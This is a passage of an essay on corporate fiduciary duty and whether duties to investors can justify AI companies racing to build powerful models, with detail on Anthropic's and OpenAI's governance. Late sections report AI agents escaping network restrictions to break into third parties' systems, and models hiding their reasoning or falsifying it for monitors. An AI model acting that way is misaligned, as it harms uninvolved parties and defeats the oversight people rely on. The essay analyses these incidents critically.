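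Shareholders usually have to bring this kind of complaint as a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Directors can often get the suit dismissed early. Delaware also lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or for knowingly breaking the law.

The rule would give the same protection from shareholder lawsuits to a board that studied the dust and decided against a filter that no statute required.

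The best-known case that directors lost is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Supreme Court of Michigan decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although his company had ample cash. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of industry, and that the shareholders had got back more than they had put in. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court held that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered it to pay out about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford from building a new factory, because judges are not business experts.

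The founders of craigslist, a website on which most advertisements were free, adopted a plan that would have made it ruinously expensive for eBay, which owned 28 percent of the shares, to buy more. They defended the plan as a way to protect the site's public-service mission. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the plan because directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of shareholders, though the court did not order craigslist to charge for advertisements.

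Ford and the craigslist founders lost partly because they openly said they were not trying to benefit their shareholders. If the founders had argued that free advertisements brought in visitors and made the site more valuable, eBay would have had a much harder time winning its case.

Courts enforce a stricter duty when a company is for sale. In *Revlon* (1986), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors who have decided to sell must get the best price they can. According to *Hohfeld in the Boardroom* (Tallarita, 2026), this duty is workable because the board has only a few offers to choose from and anyone can see which is the highest. Nobody could check in the same way whether a company should have fitted a filter at its factory, opened a branch in Ohio or cut its prices.

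In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says he thinks Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by rejecting Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had believed he was the wrong person to police public debate. His claim may be too strong because, as Tallarita notes, a board that has not decided to sell can usually refuse an unsolicited offer.

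### A duty or a privilege

Tallarita takes his terms from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal scholar who held that every legal relation connects two people and concerns one particular act. If shareholders have a right that the manager leave out the filter, she has a duty to them to leave it out. If they have no such right, she has a *privilege* to fit it, which means only that fitting it would not breach any duty to them.

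Executives who blame the law for a harmful decision are claiming that they had a legal duty to make it, when in most cases they had only a privilege, meaning that the law allowed the decision but did not require it. Tallarita describes corporate law as giving managers broad privilege, limited by specific duties. Managers owe some of those duties to shareholders, as in a *Revlon* sale, and others to the state or to people whom the company might injure. A manager who owes shareholders no duty to avoid a decision may still owe that duty to the company's neighbours.

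Legal scholars disagree about whether directors have a general duty to maximise value. Lynn Stout called *Dodge* an oddity with little relevance to modern practice. Jonathan Macey replied that the law does require directors to maximise profit, even though shareholders can hardly ever enforce it, and compared the requirement to the 55 mph speed limit on a Connecticut parkway where almost nobody drives below 70. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, holds that directors must make shareholders' welfare their only end, and that a director who *admits* to another has breached her duty.

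Tallarita thinks these views amount to the same thing for anyone who judges a right by whether a court will enforce it. He suggests a cynic could say that the only real duty is to avoid announcing a plan to reduce shareholder value.

The difference still matters to a conscientious director. If Strine is right, a director who fits the filter only for the neighbours' sake is breaking the law, and knowing that nobody will catch her may not comfort her. She also has to choose between giving her real reason and giving a safer one, so she would be under pressure to hide her motive even if the law left her free to fit the filter.

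A privilege also does not protect her from interference. Hohfeld discussed a case in which the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to leave him alone while he tries. Shareholders are in much the same position as the owners. They may have no right to stop the board from buying the filter, but they can sell their shares or try to elect somebody else.

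Directors have often felt this pressure even without court rulings. Loewenstein and Geyer describe activist investors who threatened the jobs of managers who put other goals first. In 1993, Congress stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of an executive's pay from their taxable income unless the excess depended on performance. Companies responded by granting stock options, which are worth something only if the share price rises. Congress removed the exception for performance pay in 2017, but by then a generation of executives had grown used to watching the share price. An executive in this position has a strong incentive to raise the price and may easily mistake that incentive for a duty.

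### Ethical reasons and illegal profits

The conscientious director can find some support in the work of the American Law Institute, on which Goodpaster and Holloran relied. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its statements of the law but do not have to. Principle 2.01 of its 1994 *Principles of Corporate Governance* makes profit and shareholder gain a company's objective, and then adds three qualifications that apply even when they bring in no extra profit:

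- The company must obey the law to the same extent as a person must.
- It may take account of ethical considerations that people reasonably regard as appropriate to responsible business.
- It may devote a reasonable amount to charity and other public purposes.

Under the second qualification, the board may fit the filter for the neighbours' sake and say so.

The Institute's members approved a restated version of the principle in 2022. Under it, a company's objective is to enhance its economic value within the law, and in states like Delaware it does this for the shareholders' benefit. While doing so, it may consider its workers, suppliers and customers, the community, the environment and the ethics of responsible business. The new version still separately permits charitable gifts, whether or not they add value, but it has no such separate permission for ethical considerations. One could read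 this as allowing a company to be ethical only while it is pursuing value, so the 1994 wording is safer for a board that expects to lose money on the filter.

Both versions say only that a company *may* consider ethics, whereas Goodpaster held that the manager must fit the filter.

The law comes closest to the nemo dat principle when profit depends on a crime. In April 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders accused the directors of letting managers flout safety rules to save money, and asked the Court of Chancery to block the company's sale to a competitor. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), Strine, then a judge on that court, allowed the sale. But he wrote that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware company by knowingly making it break the law for profit.

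Suppose the factory's dust is illegal and the $3 million is mostly fines. Leaving out the filter would make the shareholders $5 million richer, but under *Massey* a board that knowingly left it out would be disloyal *to the company*. The board could not defend itself by showing that the fines were cheaper than the filter, or that every shareholder was pleased. This rule covers only illegal acts, so it would not have helped the people exposed to Toxin B.

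### Shareholders' other investments

Most people who own shares own them in many companies, often through a pension or an index fund. Suppose a woman has $1,000 in Meta and $99,000 in the rest of the market. If Meta does something that raises its value by 10 percent but harms the wider economy enough to reduce the value of her other shares by 0.2 percent, she gains $100 and loses $198, so she would have been better off if Meta's directors had passed up the gain.

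James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made an argument of this kind in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He claimed that directors owe a duty to their diversified shareholders not to increase the company's profits at the expense of the economy as a whole. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. It held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, whatever else the shareholders own.

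The decision is understandable, because a board cannot run a company to suit a million different portfolios. But it means that the shareholder to whom directors owe loyalty is partly a legal abstraction, someone with no other savings and no exposure to pollution. Appeals to shareholders' interests are therefore less about actual people than they sound. A manager who says she is protecting a retired teacher's savings may be protecting the 1 percent invested in her company and damaging the rest.

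*McRitchie* concerned what directors must do for investors who also own shares in other companies. It did not prohibit Meta from avoiding harm to the economy. Meta's directors could still choose a slower or safer course if they thought it would protect the company from lawsuits, regulation or the loss of its users' trust.

### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013, Delaware has let companies become public benefit corporations, whose charters name some benefit to the public. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. A director of such a company can openly justify buying a filter to protect its neighbours' health, without claiming that the filter will pay for itself.

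The statute gives directors wide discretion in meeting the duty to balance. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it. The neighbours cannot enforce the duty, because only shareholders may sue over it. Those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a company on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, if that is less. The neighbours could still sue for their injuries under ordinary law, as they could sue any other company.

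Tallarita suggests that shareholders of a public benefit corporation might have a right against a clearly unbalanced decision. In less extreme cases, directors seem to have another privilege, which is to give up profit openly. He thinks reformers who widen such privileges are betting on the benevolence of the people who will use them. Unless that benevolence can be verified, he recommends pairing the privilege with enforceable duties or countervailing powers.

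Some evidence supports his caution. Many states have passed "other-constituency" statutes, which let directors consider workers, customers and communities when they sell a company. Tallarita and two colleagues examined mergers in those states and found that company leaders had generally not used this freedom to bargain for protections for these groups. Perhaps the groups sometimes needed none, but directors who are allowed to protect them won't necessarily do so.

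Until recently, publicly traded public benefit corporations were fairly small. ABC News cites the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva as examples. No company as large as Anthropic or OpenAI, the two leading AI developers that have adopted the form, had tried it before.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to the prospectus it filed that October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its board could therefore delay a model it thought dangerous without having to show that the delay was good for the share price.

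Anthropic's investors have very little power to stop it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. Everyone else votes on the other three, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1 percent of that vote. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic's stock after the offering, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns ordinary investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

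An investor could sue if she held $2 million in shares. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, that is about 22,500 shares, a small holding for a pension fund. She would then have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, had not informed themselves, or had approved a delay that no person of sound judgment could have approved. If they had read a serious safety report before voting to wait, she would almost certainly lose.

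The founders and the trustees are therefore the people who could replace the board, whether or not it is cautious. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shares. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

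Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. It is unclear who inside Anthropic would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule that such decisions go to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

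Anthropic's contracts may restrict it more than its shareholders do. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. If a delay cut Anthropic's income, it would still owe its suppliers. The offering and a private sale of shares alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic could pay that first year's bills even if a delay were expensive. A slowdown of several years would be harder to afford. But the contracts require Anthropic only to pay for the computers, and no supplier has a right to make it use them to build the most powerful model it can.

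### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object when it reorganised its business in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which held 26 percent of the corporation's shares. The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a set of conditions.

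Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors of OpenAI's business may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security matters. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, called this the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general won.

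On safety, then, OpenAI's directors have less freedom to favour investors than Anthropic's, who must weigh investors' interests alongside other interests. In Hohfeld's terms, OpenAI's directors owe the state a duty not to consider profit in safety decisions. An OpenAI director who approved a dangerous release because she believed she owed it to the shareholders would breach the company's agreement with the state.

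How directors must decide depends on whether a decision counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model that can help people make weapons plainly does. Ordering another $10 billion of chips, or starting to train a larger model because a competitor has done so, might look purely commercial, although it could affect safety just as much. For commercial decisions, directors go back to balancing interests, including those of investors.

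The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which is outside management, has the legal power to require changes to safety procedures and to stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Day to day, however, Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him decides whether a model is safe enough, after advice from an internal group.

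Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and may find it hard to restrain decisions they approved there. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware tried to reduce the overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, should not sit on the business's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board as an observer without a vote.

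Only OpenAI's foundation can appoint the directors of the business, but it is not alone in being able to remove them, according to Not For Private Gain. Shareholders with a large enough stake could sue over the directors' balancing duty, as they could at Anthropic. But an investor who complained that the board had ignored her profits in a safety decision would be objecting to something the board had agreed to do. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that the attorneys general could go to court if the board broke that agreement. They must also receive 21 days' notice of any restriction on the foundation's powers. A member of the public who feared the release of a model has no comparable right.

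Directors who have the legal right to make a decision may still be unable to make it last. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

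### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers have no public benefit in their governing charters. Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, and Microsoft are ordinary companies. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, but it dropped that status in 2024 and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Who can replace the board | What a shareholder would have to prove to defeat a slowdown |
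|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Trust for four seats, founders for three | That no sensible person could have approved it, or a conflict or failure to inform |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Mainly the foundation | The same, but investors' profits do not count in safety decisions |
| Alphabet | Ordinary company | Founders, through shares with ten votes each | A conflict, a failure to inform, or no rational business reason |
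| Meta | Ordinary company | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each | The same as at Alphabet |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company | Shareholders, with one vote a share | Much the same |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | Musk | Much the same |

All four ordinary companies could lawfully delay releasing a model. Their directors would have to be more careful than Anthropic's about the reasons they gave, because a board that said it no longer cared about the shareholders would resemble the founders of craigslist. But an AI company has plenty of business reasons for caution. An unsafe model can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and provoke new regulation, and a court would not try to judge whether six more months of testing were worth the lost sales.

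Where a founder controls the votes, his opinion matters more than any of this. At Meta, the other shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg if he wanted the company to wait, and directors who insisted on waiting when he wanted to hurry could lose their seats at the next election. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have the same kind of power at Alphabet if they vote together, and Musk has it at SpaceX. SpaceX is a Texas company, and since 2025 Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3 percent of the shares, for bringing a derivative suit. At a company as valuable as SpaceX, a 3 percent minimum could rule out nearly every shareholder.

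Microsoft, a Washington State company, has no controlling founder, so ordinary investors choose its board. Those investors would still find it hard to remove directors for being too cautious. Loewenstein and Geyer point out that a board can spend the company's money campaigning for its own re-election, while challengers have to pay for their own campaigns. But a few large funds could remove the directors if the funds agreed that a slowdown had gone on too long. Microsoft's directors might therefore lose their seats by slowing down, although the law does not forbid it.

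## The argument that duties to investors justify racing to build AI

Several people who run AI companies say that their technology could do terrible harm, but they keep making it more powerful. They could say that they have a duty to their investors, which is how Rose's directors defended leaving Toxin B uncontrolled. If this defence fails for a factory, it should fail for an AI company too, but AI companies have other defences that the factory lacked.

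### What executives say

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down improvements to its most capable models, known as frontier models, so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He did not ask companies to stop training models. Other leaders soon replied, and anyone who thought companies owed it to investors to move fast had an obvious chance to say so.

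*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports tech leaders' replies to Amodei, and none of them mentions a duty to investors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with Amodei. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg said every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and Huang said market forces were enough.

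Competition is a prominent reason the leaders give for continuing to build powerful models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that July asking for an international system that could slow AI development. Amodei signed it too. According to The Decoder, the petition's central claim is that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. Mowshowitz finds a similar concern in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their own successors, and it will not slow down alone.

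Another reason is rivalry between countries. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape the rules that govern it. Amodei adds that Anthropic can make the industry safer through a "race to the top", in which it shows that a company can build AI carefully and still make money, so that others have to compete on safety.

When the leaders mention profit, they tend to say that it should come second. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, partly because of unfinished safety work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's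 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summed up the new position of the four biggest AI companies as safety over growth, "even at a cost".

This is weak evidence about their motives, because praising caution is easy and a chief executive who said she was endangering the public for her shareholders would be unpopular. According to Quartz, Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in an earlier essay, but being tempted by money is different from believing one has a duty to earn it for somebody else.

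Others say more about investors than the executives do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors have bet on speed and that their capital "will not let the companies slow down". This describes pressure on the companies but doesn't settle whether that pressure makes racing permissible. We should therefore treat the argument from duties to investors as one that someone could make on the executives' behalf, not as a position they have taken.

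### From returns to risk

The argument has two premises:

- Executives owe their investors the best returns they can get.
- Racing to build more powerful AI will secure those returns.

It concludes that executives may race, even though racing exposes everybody else to a risk of catastrophe.

Both premises are doubtful. Corporate law seldom requires directors to choose the most profitable course, and racing could lose money if, for example, a dangerous model drove customers away. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because premises about what executives owe investors don't establish what executives may do to other people.

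The argument that duties to investors justify racing to build AI depends on the premise that such a duty can make it permissible to impose a risk that would otherwise wrong the people exposed to it. This premise conflicts with the nemo dat principle, because investors cannot give an executive a permission that they don't have themselves.

A defender of racing could reply that investors do have the right to risk an AI catastrophe. Dust from a factory certainly harms the neighbours, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen, and some risks are permissible. If a shareholder may take the risk of building a powerful AI model herself, she can hire someone to build it for her. We therefore need to know how large a risk an owner may impose on others.

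### Whether a sole owner could take the risk

Suppose a woman is the sole owner of an AI company. If she trains her next model now, she will make $100 billion. If she waits two years for better safety methods, a competitor will take the market and she will make nothing. She believes that training the model now adds 1 percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone. May she train it now?

There are about 8 billion people, so a 1 percent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This is an average over many such gambles, since any single one kills either everybody or nobody. She would gain $1,250 for each expected death, and I think nearly everyone would say she may not do it.

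Some people in the industry put the danger above 1 percent. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported in October that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had said the month before that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh) reports that Altman has acknowledged that AI could escape human control.

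These estimates are for AI in general, not for the risk any one company adds, and nobody can check them against past cases as an insurer can check the accident rate of delivery vans. A company might add much less than 10 percent, especially if its rivals would build similar models anyway. But the owner in the example adds only a tenth of the lowest figure in Amodei's range, and that seems far too much.

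A catastrophe need not kill everyone. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was thinking of smaller-scale events between May and July, when agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

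Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the economic damage was small, but Hugging Face was a third party that had not agreed to take part in another company's tests. A man whose dog escapes and digs up his neighbour's garden owes her an apology and a better fence, whether he keeps the dog for pleasure or is looking after it for a client.

People will disagree about how much risk an owner may take. Some will say that no chance of human extinction is acceptable for the sake of profit. Others will accept a one-in-a-billion chance, since we let airlines fly over cities without demanding perfect safety. Let *L* be the largest risk the owner may impose on the public, given all the reasons for and against building the model.

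Now suppose she sells her shares to 100,000 investors and hires a chief executive to run the company. The model is no safer, and the public has not agreed to anything new. If *L* was one in a billion while she owned the company, it is still one in a billion for the investors, and they cannot give the chief executive a higher limit than their own. The principle implies that *L* does not rise just because the person imposing the risk is working for somebody else, though it does not determine what *L* is.

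Some of the profit will go to retired teachers, but that doesn't give the chief executive a nobler reason than the owner could have had, since she could have promised them all of her profit. If that promise had raised her limit at all, it would have been because the teachers needed the money, not because she was their agent. It could hardly have raised her limit far, just as delivering pensions doesn't entitle a man to drive through a crowd.

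### Investors would replace a cautious chief executive

Suppose the chief executive wants to hold back a new model for a year, and her investors threaten to dismiss her. Ordinary shareholders at Anthropic could not dismiss her because they lack the votes, but shareholders at Microsoft might be able to. Even formal authority to pause a release can be fragile, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether it would survive a missed revenue target.

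The threat gives her an excuse at best. We would excuse a bank clerk who opened the safe at gunpoint. But few people would excuse a chief executive for endangering the whole world to keep her job, since she will probably find another if she loses it. The investors would also be behaving badly, because if they may not take the risk themselves, they may not punish her for refusing to take it for them.

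She has a better argument if her successor would be more reckless. Suppose she can delay the model for three months, while anyone the investors would replace her with would release it at once. Staying makes a catastrophe less likely, which could justify it. This justification doesn't come from the investors, since the director of a government laboratory could use it too. It also supports delaying the model for as long as she can rather than racing to build it.

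People can easily deceive themselves with this argument, because almost anyone in a bad organisation can imagine a worse replacement. Umoh compares the choice to the one the economist Albert Hirschman described between leaving an organisation and staying to change it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left in September 2026 and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". If a chief executive stays to make her company more careful, we can fairly ask what it has done more carefully because of her.

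### A less careful rival would win

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might still build it because she believes less careful people will otherwise build it first. This is the most serious argument for racing, and the nemo dat principle does not refute it. The argument would be equally strong for a sole owner, a charity or a government, because it depends on what will happen to the public, not on investors' returns.

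Whether the argument succeeds depends on how the careful company's entry affects everyone else. Suppose that if the company stays out, its rival will build a powerful model with a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it enters, each company is equally likely to build such a model first, and only the first model matters. But both companies will hurry more than either would alone.

| | Careful company stays out | It joins, and both hurry a little | It joins, and both hurry a lot |
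|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk if the careful company is first | – | 3% | 5% |
| Risk if the rival is first | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Overall risk | 6% | 5% | 7% |

In the last column, the careful company makes the world more dangerous by joining the race, even though it is much more careful than its rival. So it cannot justify racing just on the grounds that its own models are safer. It also has to consider how much it will speed up its rivals.

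Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that competition may lead AI companies to sacrifice safety for the next product, and Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But a careful company that succeeds might raise standards elsewhere, as Amodei hopes. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, OpenAI promised to do the same. This supports his hope, though companies can copy a promise to admit evaluators more easily than a decision to earn less money.

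If a company races only to keep AI out of careless hands, it should also be content for another careful company to win, which its investors might dislike. Felstead quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. A duty to get investors the best returns would require OpenAI to overtake that project if it could. The safety argument and the investor argument can therefore conflict, and an executive who used both would have to say which one she would follow when they do.

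People sometimes cite the rival to make a weaker claim, that slowing down would put the company out of business. Like von Kriegstein's "everyone else does it", this is at most an excuse, and only if the company's survival is at stake and it has tried to change the situation. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year, so a delay of a few months would not put it out of business.

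Several of the companies have at least asked for the situation to change. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators immediately, but left limits on the rate of progress to an agreement between companies. One obstacle to such an agreement is antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from conspiring against their customers. Felstead explains that if AI companies agreed to slow down, a regulator might see them as restricting output, and that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter them. He proposes new legislation or official guidance to protect genuine cooperation on safety. Anthropic asked regulators for such guidance in 2024. An executive who says her rivals leave her no choice but to race should press for it too.

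Zuckerberg cannot easily use the excuse. He says every company can train its models at a safe pace whatever the others do, and if that is true, competition does not force Meta to go faster.

The same reasoning applies to countries. A person may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that the world would be worse if an authoritarian government controlled the most powerful AI. That is a reason to stay ahead of that government, but not to go as fast as possible. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. If so, they can slow down when the work becomes dangerous and still stay ahead. And if nobody can control the model, it does not matter much which country built it. Altman accepted part of this when he said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

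### The benefits are worth the risk

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he writes that he feels the urgency personally. Many people have lost someone in a similar way, and a slowdown might lead to more such deaths.

Roughly 60 million people die in the world each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost 30 million lives. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by a full percentage point, it would save 80 million expected lives, so it would be worth it. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million, and would cost more lives than it saved. (This counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay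 for a smaller reduction in risk.)

So people who care equally about human life can disagree about racing because they disagree about the risk and how much a delay would reduce it. Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. For anyone who agrees, the benefits are a reason to slow down a little, to improve the chance of getting them.

Like the argument about rivals, this is an independent justification that the nemo dat principle does not rule out. Investors' returns belong in the sum because investors are people who are better off with more money, but those returns count no more than anyone else's gains. A retired teacher who owns AI shares gains if her pension goes up, and so does a man whose cancer can now be cured, although no executive has a fiduciary duty to him.

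Even if the expected benefits of racing exceed the expected harms, that may not be enough to justify it. We usually think people should have some say before others gamble with their lives, and most of the world's 8 billion people have had no say about AI. Perhaps this matters less when they also stand to gain, as they do from vaccines and aeroplanes, but governments test vaccines and license aeroplanes, whereas with AI the people who expect to profit would be judging whether the public's risk was worthwhile. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and a slower pace would allow more time for that.

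### No law forbids it

A defender of racing cannot excuse or justify it by pointing out that it is legal. As with the factory's dust, the lack of a law does not mean that anybody with authority has accepted the risk.

Some of the legislators who wrote AI safety laws plainly did not believe that a company that obeyed those laws had done everything it ought to do. In a September 2026 statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to work together to slow the race. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

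*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected the idea of pacing AI because it would give China an advantage, and that he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" two days after Amodei's essay. Could a chief executive say that the American government has considered the danger and authorised her to go ahead?

I doubt that a government that dismisses a danger can make it permissible to impose that danger on people, because it has not weighed the danger and decided that people should accept it. An agency that thought the lead in a factory's dust was a hoax could not make it permissible to poison the neighbours' children. Also, most of the people at risk from AI are not American. The United States can set limits on what Americans do to each other, but it has no authority to accept a risk of death on behalf of a farmer in Kenya.

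Huang says new laws are unnecessary because each company will wait until it has something the market would appreciate. This might work for a model that gives its customers bad answers, because they will stop paying for it. It works much less well for a model that breaks into other people's computers, because the customers might appreciate such a model and the owners of those computers are not part of the sale.

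### Investors would die too

If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, it kills the shareholders too and makes their shares worthless. This possibility counts against racing because it undermines the premise that racing gets investors what they want.

If a retired teacher has $1,000 in an AI company, racing might double the value of her shares but carry a 1 percent chance of killing her, her children and everybody she knows. Most people in her position would refuse. An executive who raced for her sake would be treating her as if she cared only about that $1,000, much as the court's idea of a shareholder in *McRitchie* leaves out everything else the shareholder owns.

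This reply works best for extinction. In a smaller catastrophe, shareholders might do quite well, because they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does. The victims would have to bear whatever the company could not pay. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If racing had a good chance of making $100 billion and a small chance of doing $500 billion of damage to other people, a selfish investor with $1,000 at stake might reasonably want the company to race.

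Some investors may also accept the risk to their own lives. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who have read this and willingly take the risk have given up any complaint of their own, as did the farmers who accepted money for the dust. But even if every shareholder did so, they could not consent on behalf of people who own no shares.

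Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and suggests that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. The law requires the first kind because investors should know what might happen to their money before they hand it over. Chakravorti's proposal seems a natural extension of that idea, but investors who dislike what they read can keep their money, whereas members of the public could read the whole prospectus and still have no way to decline the risk.

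### Warnings from inside the companies

By November 2026, some of the people building the models thought the danger was close. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control. Some showed signs of hiding their reasoning, or writing a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

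Some sources thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep the most powerful future models for internal use. Researchers and other staff told Axios, which published the report, that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

The sources were anonymous, and people worried about their employer may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter. They were describing what they feared executives would do, and none is reported as saying that an executive had cited a duty to investors. The report is better evidence of what executives now know.

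The trustee would have had no excuse for the falling cornice if several surveyors had told her it was loose, even if others had disagreed. Likewise, an executive who releases a model against the advice of many of her own researchers could not say afterwards that nobody could have known.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company claimed its investors were entitled to a faster release. If the risk was above the owner's limit, investors who lose money because of a delay lose only what they could have gained by risking other people's lives without permission.

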